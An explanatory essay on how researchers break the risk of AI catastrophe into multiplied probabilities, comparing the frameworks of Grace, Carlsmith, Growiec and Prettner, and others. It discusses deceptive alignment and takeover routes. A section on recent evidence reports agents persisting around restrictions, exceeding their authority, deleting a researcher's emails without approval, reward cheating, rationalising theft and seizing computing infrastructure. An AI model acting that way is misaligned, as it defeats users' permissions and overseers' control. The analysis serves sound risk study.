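Grace explains why such AI would matter by treating thinking as a resource. Humanity does about eight billion years of thinking every year, spread fairly evenly because each person has one brain. AI could produce far more thinking, most of which could end up serving a few owners or a few goals.

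People can doubt that this will happen by any given date, or accept that it will and still ask how much AI thinking there will be. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than John von Neumann, a famously clever mathematician, probably could not take over the world, but systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. If the total amount of AI thinking grew slowly, people would have decades to learn how to handle attempts by AI to gain power.

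### AI with goals

An AI system is goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. Map software is not goal-directed, because the driver decides where to go. Companies have a good reason to build goal-directed systems, since a customer can give one an objective and leave it to work out the steps. Training might also produce such systems unintentionally, because developers search for software that performs well without knowing how it works inside, and much of this software learns by imitating people, who have goals. According to "coherence arguments", a system with inconsistent aims also has a reason to make itself more consistent, because it wastes effort undoing its own work.

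Grace doubts that these pressures lead to the dangerous kind of agent, which is close to a utility maximiser, a system that scores every possible outcome and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Control over almost anything might improve the score a little, so such a system usually has a reason to seek control over everything. But a machine could tidy a house reliably by following a huge set of reflexes, without looking for new ways to make houses tidy. A system that works on its own inconsistencies also does not always remove them. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas equal to oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it responds by ranking oranges equal to pears, its preferences are still circular.

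Customers may not want a zealous agent either. Grace pointed out in the talk that people want a wedding planner to choose the flowers, not to try to mend the family's quarrels so that the seating plan works better. She allowed that this could change if planners were known to be very good at such things. This possibility weakens the example considerably, because the chain is about AI that is good at nearly everything.

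### Bad goals

In this argument, a goal is bad if achieving it would be about as bad for people as extinction. Nobody has a full description of what people want, and goals that look compatible can conflict when resources are limited. In Grace's example, Alice wants as many cupcakes as possible at a party and Bob wants the best possible music. Both could enjoy the same party, but if they have only $200, each wants to spend all of it on their own goal. Harmful goals can also be profitable. An AI system whose only goal was to raise a company's revenue might earn a lot before it did serious damage, much of it to people outside the company.

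Even developers who had settled on a good goal would not know how to give it to a system. They train on a finite number of examples, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour on all of them. A system whose main goal was to keep running could behave well throughout training only because doing so served that goal, and then behave differently afterwards. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Grace told her audience that the argument seemed important but that she did not understand it very well.

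Grace is less impressed by the argument that good goals are a tiny target among all possible goals. Cars are a tiny fraction of possible arrangements of metal, but people still build them. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. If boredom were left out, for example, the best possible future might be one pleasant moment repeated for ever. Grace answers that this is like leaving out the nose when drawing a face from memory. Systems that learn from many photographs do not make that mistake, and systems that learn values from many examples might not either.

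The comparison with faces has two weaknesses. It is easy to see that a face has no nose, but much harder to check whether a system has acquired a value or only learned how people talk about it. Grace also mentioned that an image system asked for the most face-like face possible, instead of a typical one, may produce something horrifying. A powerful AI system might push approximately human values to a similar extreme.

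Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the step from imperfect goals to catastrophic ones. He accepts that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, but this does not mean the agent would seek power by any means, because it may care about other things too. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI systems will care so little about people that they would be willing to disempower all of them to achieve their goals. Thorstad thinks the usual examples of AI learning the wrong goal, such as a game-playing agent that collects keys and ignores the chests they open, do not come close to showing this.

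He also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everybody tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models can recognise an atrocity, but weaker evidence about how an agent will behave in the middle of a long task.

### From bad goals to a bad future

Grace told her audience she did not think the fourth step was true. Some smart AI could have bad goals, and the rest of the world together could still win. The earlier steps do not establish how much of the world's thinking such AI would do or whether that would be enough for it to win. AI Impacts therefore calls the success of the argument "a quantitative question, not an analytical one".

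AI could prevail quickly, by inventing powerful weapons or repeatedly improving itself, or slowly, by earning money and taking over decisions because it makes them better than people do. Grace argues against both routes that human power comes mostly from sharing and storing discoveries, and much less from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. So we should not expect an AI system somewhat cleverer than any person to outdo a whole society by itself. Its opponents would also have AI tools, and the wages for its work might go to its owners. But Grace thinks AI would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating.

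Grace also applies the argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from what people in general want, and they can do things far beyond any individual's abilities, yet few people expect them to end humanity. One could reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that they are not clever or consistent enough. These replies are reasonable, but they mean the argument about AI has to include the claim that AI lacks those limits. Grace concluded in 2022 that the danger was a reasonable concern, but that she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

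### Multiplying the links

Let A be the claim that very capable AI exists, B that it has goals, C that the goals are bad for humans, and D that the future turns out badly as a result. The probability that all four are true is

P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B) × P(D|A,B,C)

where the vertical bar means "given". This is the chain rule, which extends the calculation for rain and overcast mornings to four claims. If the first three steps really proved the fourth, the last factor would be 1. Grace's objection is that it is lower, so it needs an estimate like the others.

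| Probability given to each of the four links | Probability of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 66% |

Someone who thinks every link is more likely than not can still consider the outcome unlikely. If each link has a probability of 0.7, the chance that all four hold is about one in four. Small disagreements also build up. If one person gives every link 0.6 and another gives every link 0.4, they get 13% and 2.6%, a fivefold difference, although they differ by only 20 percentage points on each link.

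Changing any one link by some proportion changes the total by the same proportion. If all four links are at 0.5 and one rises by a fifth, to 0.6, the total also rises by a fifth, from 6.25% to 7.5%. But a change of ten percentage points matters much more for an unlikely link than for a likely one. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the total, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it by only an eighth. Someone improving an estimate should therefore usually spend time on the links whose probabilities could be wrong by a large factor, and little on a link that is almost certainly near 0.9.

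The rule is a theorem of probability, but the factors are hard to estimate, because each must be judged as if all the earlier claims were true. Grace thought she had probably committed the "multiple-stage fallacy" in her own estimate, which means getting too low a total by multiplying badly judged stages, but guessed that this did not matter much.

### Grace's figures for AI thinking

Grace did not put one probability on each of the four steps. She first estimated what share of AI thinking would serve bad goals. She guessed that 28% of AI systems would be agents and that an agent could use half of its thinking for its own goals, since it would have to spend the rest on the job people built it for. Agents would also get control of 20% of the thinking done by the other 72% of systems. Half of the agents' goals would be bad. Together these guesses give

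0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.07 + 0.072 ≈ 14%

which matches the total on Grace's slides. Slightly more than half of the 14% comes from tools that agents have taken over. The 20% for that takeover is therefore as important as everything she says about agents' own thinking, but in the talk she simply guessed it and moved on.

The 14% is an average share of labour, not a probability of doom. If exactly 14% of AI thinking served bad goals in every possible future, people might win every time. If all of it served bad goals in 14% of futures and none did in the rest, the average would be the same, but the probability of doom could be close to 14%. That probability depends on how often bad goals get more thinking than good ones. This depends on how the share varies between futures, and also on how much thinking goes towards good futures, because people spend a lot of theirs on other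 things.

Grace therefore built a second model with a range of values for each quantity. In 27% of the worlds it generated, more thinking went to bad futures than to good ones. This is compatible with bad futures getting an average of 14% of the thinking across all worlds. For example, they might get 45% in those worlds, where good futures get less, and 2.5% in all the others.

Grace then lowered 27% to about 18%, because AI systems with different bad goals might obstruct one another, and people might keep control of money and property even if they did less of the thinking. The reduction implies that bad goals lead to a bad future in about two thirds of the worlds where more thinking serves those goals. At the end of the talk she gave 19% for doom overall, a figure she had worked out that morning and warned she might change the next day. If it includes every other route to disaster, those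 routes add very little to her 18%. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (2026), Grace recommended a podcast version of her case for concern but gave no new number.

### The interview tree

Grace gave different figures in a 2023 interview, published as *AI Probability Trees*. To make the idea of very capable AI concrete, the interviewer asked whether AI tools would be able to run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff by 2040. Grace put the chance at 50%. If AI became that capable, she gave a 70% chance that agents would control most resources, directly or through tools. If they did, she gave a 90% chance that they would achieve their goals, and if they achieved them, a 50% chance that the goals would be bad. Multiplying the four numbers gives 15.75%.

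In the tree, the question of whether agents succeed comes before the question of whether their goals are bad, which reverses the order in the talk. The chain rule allows any order, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier answers. The 2040 deadline applies to the question about the civil service, but Grace explained the 90% partly by what she expected "in the long run", so some of the bad outcomes might come much later.

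For the last two inputs, Grace put the chance that policy would delay advanced AI by ten years at 25%, and thought such a delay would remove 30% of the badness. Multiplying these gives a reduction of 7.5%, which lowers 15.75% to 14.6%.

| Branch | Working | Result | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good but cannot run the department | 1 − 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Very capable tools, with people in control | 0.5 × 0.3 | 15% | 15% |
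| Agents block one another | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 | 3.5% | 4% |
| Agents succeed and their goals are acceptable | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 15.75% | 16% |
| Policy prevents a bad outcome | 0.1575 × 0.075 | 1.2% | 12% |
| Doom | 0.1575 × 0.925 | 14.6% | 15% |

The interviewer describes the branches as mutually exclusive and covering every possibility, so they should add up to 100%, but the published figures total 112%. The 12% for policy appears to be a misplaced decimal point, because the inputs give 1.2%. If policy really prevented doom in 12% of worlds, only about 4% would be left for doom, instead of the published 15%.

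### Changing an input because the answer feels wrong

Grace originally put the chance of bad goals at 25%. She felt this made the results too low overall, so she raised it to 50%. That doubled the probability of doom from 7.3% to 14.6%.

This may be reasonable, because a person can have good grounds for a view about the total as well as about the parts, though it can look like cheating when a calculation is meant to reveal something one did not already believe. AI Impacts notes that the likelihood of this scenario depends strongly on how likely one thought it was, before hearing the argument, that any given risk could destroy the world. Grace had also reached 19% in her talk by another method, assuming that half of AI goals would be bad. If she believed both 7% and something much higher, one of them had to change, and the rules of probability do not determine which.

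Surveyors do something similar. If the measured angles of a flat triangle add up to 183 degrees, at least one measurement is wrong, and the surveyor adjusts them until they add up to 180. Adjusting them is sensible, but the corrected total is not evidence that the surveyor measured well. Likewise, the tree's 15% is not independent support for Grace's feeling that 7% was too low, because that feeling helped produce it.

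The surveyor also knows that the angles must add up to 180 degrees, whereas Grace had only an impression of what the total should be. Her change was legitimate if 50% seemed at least as reasonable as 25% when she thought about AI goals alone. If she still believed 25% and wrote 50% to get a better answer, the tree no longer described her beliefs. The interview doesn't show which she did, although it helps that the interviewer published the original figure.

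Another way to handle the conflict is to leave the inputs alone and correct the result openly. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) revises an estimate its writer built from eleven claims a year earlier. The first version gave 37.5%, which the writer thought far too high and cut to 3.38% for reasons outside the model. The new version gives 42.2%, cut to 17.42%. The writer reported both stages, so readers can see that the final number rose fivefold mostly because the writer dropped most of the earlier reasons for the cut, and much less because of new evidence about AI.

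### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The evidence for very capable AI has strengthened since Grace gave her figures. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why* describes a massive improvement in AI agents and their uses since then. Neither development is equivalent to running a civil service department, but a 50% chance of very capable AI by 2040 now looks low. Changing that input to 90% and leaving the rest of Grace's tree alone would raise the probability of doom from 14.6% to 26%.

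The wide use of agents also supports the claim that advanced AI will have goals, at least in the weak sense of pursuing an objective through many steps. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that in one incident OpenAI disclosed, an agent kept developing a way around a restriction after its task was over. This unwanted persistence does not show that the agent had plans lasting years, which a slow takeover would probably require.

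Agents also often exceed their instructions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority users had given them in 19.2% of cases across thousands of test runs. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. The 19.2% figure can't serve as the chain's probability of bad goals, because an agent can overstep simply by losing track of an instruction. This apparently happened when one deleted the emails of a safety researcher at Meta who had told it to wait for her approval. An agent can also overstep because training taught it to. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that OpenAI's scoring programs had rewarded cheating they failed to detect.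 If he is right, that supports the claim that developers cannot reliably give AI the goals they intend, though the resulting goals may be far less harmful than ones that would lead to extinction.

One of these cases bears on Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a model that raised the ethical question in its own reasoning, found an excuse and carried on. The funds had no real value, so the harm was slight, but the case shows that a model can recognise a moral objection and still go ahead. Thorstad's argument depends on that recognition affecting what the model does.

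Evidence on whether AI with bad goals would prevail is mixed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference that they had also taken control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to solve a test and that their actions were unintended. OpenAI sometimes took months to discover smaller incidents, but people did discover them and now have warnings to act on. These warnings have made the writer of the 17.42% estimate more hopeful that people would identify and stop a dangerous system in time, though the writer still gives this only a 30% chance. None of these agents was trying to defeat a whole society, so the incidents are weak evidence of who would win if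 one tried.

The evidence provides little information about the central question about bad goals, which is whether developers can give acceptable goals to systems much more capable than themselves. After a year of news, the same writer changed several other inputs but not the one for this question. This limits how far progress in AI can settle the overall disagreement. Certainty that very capable AI will exist by 2040 could only double Grace's result, because her first input was already 50%. If two people give bad goals probabilities of 5% and 90% and agree about everything else, their results will still differ by a factor of eighteen.

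## Other ways of dividing the same outcome

Grace's four steps are one way to divide the path from today's AI to a bad future. Other writers ask separately about commercial incentives, the decision to release a system, attempts to repair the damage or the price of computing. The choice of steps affects the total probability, because each extra requirement excludes some futures and each extra route to disaster adds some. People may also give a probability for the overall outcome that doesn't match their probabilities for the parts.

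### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims came true. The premises concern "APS" systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what power over people would achieve.

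| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Credence | A way it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | AI progress takes longer |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems do the work instead |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth releasing | 40% | Training and testing remove most power-seeking |
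| 4. Some released systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | People respond to earlier, smaller accidents |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | The world acts once the damage is obvious |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems create a good future |

Multiplying these gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

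In Carlsmith's premise about safe and unsafe systems, a system can count as safe without having perfect goals, as long as it would not seek power in the situations it would actually meet. He expects perfect goals to be very hard to achieve but is much less sure that this lower standard is hard to meet, because developers can also limit what a system is able to do and where people use it. The premise also compares the difficulty of building a safe system with that of building an unsafe one that companies would still want to deploy. Few companies would want to deploy a visibly dangerous system, so an unsafe one would be deployed only if it hid its aims, its developers misjudged it, or competition pushed them to take a risk they knew about.

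Grace covers everything from bad goals to a bad future in two steps, whereas Carlsmith includes several points at which people could notice the problem and respond. His threshold of a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the end of human power. A reader who thinks a superintelligent system would strike once, without warning, won't see that damage and disempowerment as separate steps, and should give the premise about disempowerment a probability near 1.

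The total leaves out some disasters of the same kind. For example, somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He doesn't count disasters in which AI gives power to the wrong humans.

He also tried low and high probabilities for the premises, which gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever he had been thinking about. In a May 2022 note he raised the estimate to above 10% but gave no new probabilities for the premises, so readers cannot tell whether he had changed his mind about timing, alignment or the world's response.

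An appendix divides the argument into three premises instead of six. Carlsmith gave 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the longer version because it no longer assumes strong incentives. With his 80% probability of strong incentives, the two figures are consistent if he would give 15% where incentives are weak, since 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35. The shorter version should have the higher total, because it covers every future in the longer version and some others, but the difference is much smaller than the effect of his mood on his estimates. Carlsmith admits that the check is weak, because by then he was used to thinking in six premises.

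*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument in another way, with a separate claim that some AI systems will know what they are and will be able to tell training from real use. Anyone who gives that claim a probability below 1 will get a lower total, unless they raise the later probabilities to reflect how much more dangerous such a system would be.

### What reviewers and superforecasters did with the premises

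Twelve invited reviewers published their own estimates. Thorstad's total was the lowest, at 0.00002%, largely because he gave only a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build and a 0.5% chance that the damage would grow into disempowerment. Soares's was the highest, at more than 77%. The median was about 3%.

Two reviewers each reached a total of 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace gave only a 10% chance to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance to a trillion dollars of damage if the earlier premises held. An anonymous software engineer gave the same two premises 90% and 10%. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow and their other estimates stayed the same, Wallace's total would rise to about 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%. Someone who saw only the two totals would expect both reviewers to react to the news in the same way.

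Some reviewers objected to dividing the argument into six claims. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called 5% much too low and assigned probabilities to three claims instead: 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave six credences that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, partly because he thought using so many steps lowered the result. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, got 0.4% by multiplying, but commented in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that beforehand he would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent.

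Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, then recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for a review by superforecasters. These are generalists who have forecast accurately, mostly on short-range questions. Twenty-one of them, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, gave probabilities for the premises independently in September 2022. They then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another, and more superforecasters joined. In May 2023 Good Judgment reopened the questions and took the median of everyone's latest forecasts.

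| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

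The superforecasters were about twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith up to the third row. They thought dangerous systems would be easier to build than safe ones and that companies would want them. The totals differ because of what they expected to happen afterwards, mainly because they gave a 5% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would turn into permanent disempowerment. To move closer together, the two sides would therefore need evidence about how well people contain a system that has already done great harm. Evidence that AI systems are hard to align would do little to narrow the gap.

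In percentage points, the superforecasters disagreed most about the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. In the first round, eleven gave it at least 75%, eight gave it 20% or less, and two gave it 50%. When opinion is this split, a few people can move the median a long way, and it fell from 76.5% to 40% by May 2023. But the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, so the ratio between two answers matters more than the difference, and by ratio the superforecasters disagreed even more about two other premises. Their answers ranged from 0.001% to 100% on a trillion dollars of damage, and from 0% (possibly rounded) to 70% on disempowerment.

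In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith (2023) regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics, on which he has less reason to defer to forecasters. The answer can also depend on how "existential catastrophe" is defined. Grey and Segerie's definition includes permanent disempowerment by AI, which makes the premise automatically true and would raise the product of the superforecasters' probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%.

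The superforecasters also estimated the probability that all six premises are true. Their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. The use of medians may explain part of the gap. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 100% and 20%, another gives them 20% and 100%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%, but the forecasters' own totals are 20%, 20% and 4%, with a median of 20%. Some individuals' answers were also inconsistent. For example, one of the AI experts gave six probabilities that multiply to 0.4% but an overall figure of 15%.

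The group's estimate was higher again for a broader question. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived, a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe. The later deadline or the wider range of disasters could explain the increase. The gap between their 40% for AGI and 80% for APS systems is harder to explain, although an APS system needs to excel at only some tasks. Carlsmith wrote in October 2023 that the exercise had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view but had not changed it much, mainly because the written arguments had not persuaded him.

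### A tree with two routes to doom

A chain has only one way to reach disaster. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a tree with two. They first published the paper in 2025 and revised it in April 2026. Their tree starts with transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans and without their help. It has four inputs:

- p1 is the probability that transformative AI arrives.
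- p2 is the probability that it then takes over the world's key decisions.
- p3 is the probability that its goals are misaligned when it does.
- p4 is the probability that an AI with acceptable goals at that point fails to stay correctable.

The probability of doom is

p1p2p3 + p1p2(1 − p3)p4

The first term covers AI that is misaligned from the start, and the second covers AI that starts out aligned but that people can no longer correct if something goes wrong. Growiec and Prettner think this could happen because an AI system's goals may change as it develops or learns new facts, and they expect any takeover to be irreversible.

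If all four inputs are 0.5, the two terms are 0.125 and 0.0625, and the total is about 19%. A chain of four links at 0.5 gives about 6%. Without the fourth input, the tree would give 12.5%. That input can only raise the total, unlike an extra link in a chain, which can only lower it.

Growiec and Prettner also use "takeover" in a milder sense than most discussions of doom do. In their account, people might hand over decisions voluntarily because AI decides faster and more cheaply, and firms that refused would lose to firms that agreed. This could make everyone enormously wealthy, so an optimist can set p2 at 0.9 and still have a low p(doom). In Carlsmith's argument, humans lose power against their will near the end of the chain, and he sees only a 5% chance that things are all right after that. Copying a probability of "takeover" from one scheme into the other would therefore badly distort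 the result.

Growiec and Prettner also fill in the tree for several named people. They chose the values themselves to illustrate different positions, without asking those people, so the values are not evidence of what anyone believes. The tree leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse of AI by humans, so Growiec and Prettner think the total risk is greater than their analysis suggests.

### Multiplying the ways safety could fail

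A 5% chance of catastrophe is also a 95% chance of avoiding it. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the earlier version of Carlsmith's report, made this conversion and thought 95% was far too confident. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also base their method on survival in *AI Survival Stories*, where they identify four main ways humanity could survive.

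| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Money, talent and recent progress all suggest that AI will keep improving |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race, and all of them would have to stop |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | AI and humans may compete for resources, and humans plan to control AI |
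| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI with destructive goals | More powerful AI needs ever more reliable safeguards |

Any one of these layers is enough to prevent doom, so doom requires all four to fail. Its probability is the product of each layer's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to being stranded on a desert island that boats from two companies might visit. The relevant probability for the second company is its chance of sending a boat if the first does not.

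The arithmetic is the same as for a chain of steps to disaster. If the technical plateau layer fails, very capable AI exists, which is the first link in Grace's chain. If alignment fails, the AI has destructive goals, and if oversight also fails, it achieves them. Someone who gives every layer an even chance of failing gets a 6% chance of disaster, just as in her chain. The difference is that a sceptic, who can dismiss a detailed story of destruction as speculative, here has to say which layer will hold and why.

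Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to rule out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in their survival stories. Whether that follows depends on what counts as significant. To get doom down to 1% with four equally reliable layers, a person needs to think that each has a 68% chance of holding after the earlier ones have failed. To get it down to 0.1%, they need 82%. Neither figure looks absurd for a single layer. A better argument for the conclusion is that 68% is hard to defend four times in a row, especially for the last layer, where a person has to imagine a world in which extremely powerful AI exists, no ban has held and the AI's goals are destructive.

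The time frame makes that harder, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. A technical barrier that lasts until 2070 would make Carlsmith's first premise false, but it wouldn't be enough for what they call a technical plateau. A ban would have to hold for millennia, with no country or company ever having both the wish and the means to break it. They also count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as doom, but not a future in which AI rules politically and leaves people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

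Two of Carlsmith's reviewers saw survival differently. Soares thought survival was the outcome with many requirements, and the forecaster Eli Lifland wanted more attention to what winning would take. On this view, a lasting good outcome needs several things to go right, so it is not enough for one layer to hold. If it needs four, each with a probability of 0.5, the probability of survival is 6% and of doom 94%. Both pictures are consistent with the rules of probability. The choice between them depends on whether one success, such as a well-aligned system, would protect everyone from the next developer's badly aligned one.

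### Ten steps to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used a much longer chain for an earlier part of the question. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest on whether AGI would arrive by 2043. The judges' own probabilities ranged from about 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already in large-scale use, which they called transformative AGI.

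| Group | Steps and their probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Suitable algorithms 60%; a way to learn faster than humans 40% | 24% |
| Running cost | Below $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker 16% | 16% |
| Production | Cheap, capable robots 60%; enough chips and power 46% | 28% |
| Deliberate delay | No derailment by regulation 70%; none by delay that AI itself causes 90% | 63% |
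| Shocks | No derailment by war 70%, by pandemics 90% or by depressions 95% | 60% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The writers admitted that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but said their steps were general enough to cover different routes to AGI. They also said they had taken the conditions seriously, for example by assuming that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today and face a greater risk of war.

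The steps in the table could be grouped differently. The essay has ten steps in its summary and about seven in its introduction, which combines war, pandemics and depressions into one. Regrouping doesn't change a consistent person's total, so anyone who accepts 70%, 90% and 95% as the chances of avoiding those three must give 60% to avoiding them all. A person asked only about the combined step might well have said 80%, which would have raised the total by a third.

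The deadline is still more than sixteen years away, so events have not settled any of the steps. Events so far have tested the software steps most directly. The olympiad medals and the spread of AI agents since 2025 make suitable algorithms look more than 60% likely, though neither shows that AI can learn every kind of job faster than a person. Yet certainty about both software steps would raise the total only to 1.7%, and adding certainty about the running cost would raise it to 10%. None of the five derailments has stopped AI progress so far, which would raise the chance of avoiding all five from 38% to about 44% if the danger were spread evenly over the years to 2043. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected much of the danger to come later, as AGI drew near.

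Rapid progress does not refute their forecast, because they also predicted "stunning advancements in AI". Growiec and Prettner wrote in April 2026 that the transformative economic effects were still to come, and reported a median forecast of 2032 for transformative AI on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The chain puts the probability of something similar by 2043 at 0.4%. The two forecasts are very hard to reconcile unless the Metaculus forecasters had a much less demanding test in mind.

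Even a perfect estimate from this chain would be the wrong input for most calculations of p(doom). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered a question about AI that does most of the world's work, so their chain requires robots and low prices. But a system that designed a deadly virus would need to do so only once, at any price. They acknowledge that superhuman AI could be dangerous even if it cost too much to employ widely, and such AI would not contradict their forecast.

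### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What it counts | What it treats as required | What it omits | Total if every input is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's four links | A bad long-term future caused by AI with bad goals | AI that has goals and prevails | Misuse and other routes | 6% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | Strong incentives, and $1 trillion of damage before disempowerment | Misuse, and power-seeking by systems that are not APS | 1.6% |
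| Growiec and Prettner | Doom after an AI takeover | Transformative AI that takes over key decisions | Accidents and misuse | 19% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy within a few thousand years | Failure of all four layers | Loss of political control alone | 6% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Transformative AGI by 2043, whether good or bad | Robots, low running costs and no derailment | Powerful AI that is expensive or rare | 0.1% |

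The last column ranges from 0.1% to 19% even though every input is the same. If someone writes 0.5 whenever they are unsure, their result will therefore mostly reflect which scheme they used. A person with settled views would not write 0.5 in every box, because the boxes are for different questions.

The same future can also count as an AI catastrophe in one scheme but not in another. Suppose that in 2060 terrorists use an obedient AI system to design a virus that kills everyone. Cappelen and colleagues would count this as doom, since they include misuse by terrorists among the dangers of powerful AI. Neither Carlsmith nor Growiec and Prettner would include it in their totals, because the system never sought power or took over any decisions.

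## Errors that multiplication invites

Someone who assigns a probability of 0.5 to every step gets a lower final probability with each step they add. The multiple-stage fallacy, which Grace suspected in her own estimate, produces estimates that are too low in this way. Yudkowsky thinks it makes staged estimates misleading in general, because people can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough stages, including events that go on to happen.

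### Silver's forecast for Trump

Yudkowsky's example is an August 2015 article by Nate Silver, an American statistician known for his election forecasts. Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president (extract in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom*, 2015). According to *multiple stage fallacy*, Silver thought Trump had to get through six stages, from an early free-for-all among the candidates to a possible fight at the party convention, and had at best a 50% chance at each. Six stages at 50% give 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

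By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% for the remaining two stages. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes his later admission that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

Trump's victory does not by itself show that 2% was too low, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The gap between Silver's 25% and the market's 75% for the later stages is better evidence. If we keep Silver's 50% for each of the first four stages and use the market's 75% for the rest combined, the total is 4.7%, three times as high. This comparison is still a little unfair to him, because people betting in March also knew which rivals had dropped out and how large Trump's wins had been. Yudkowsky also picked a forecast that had failed, so this example cannot show how often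 staged estimates come out too low.

### Judging a link as if the earlier ones had happened

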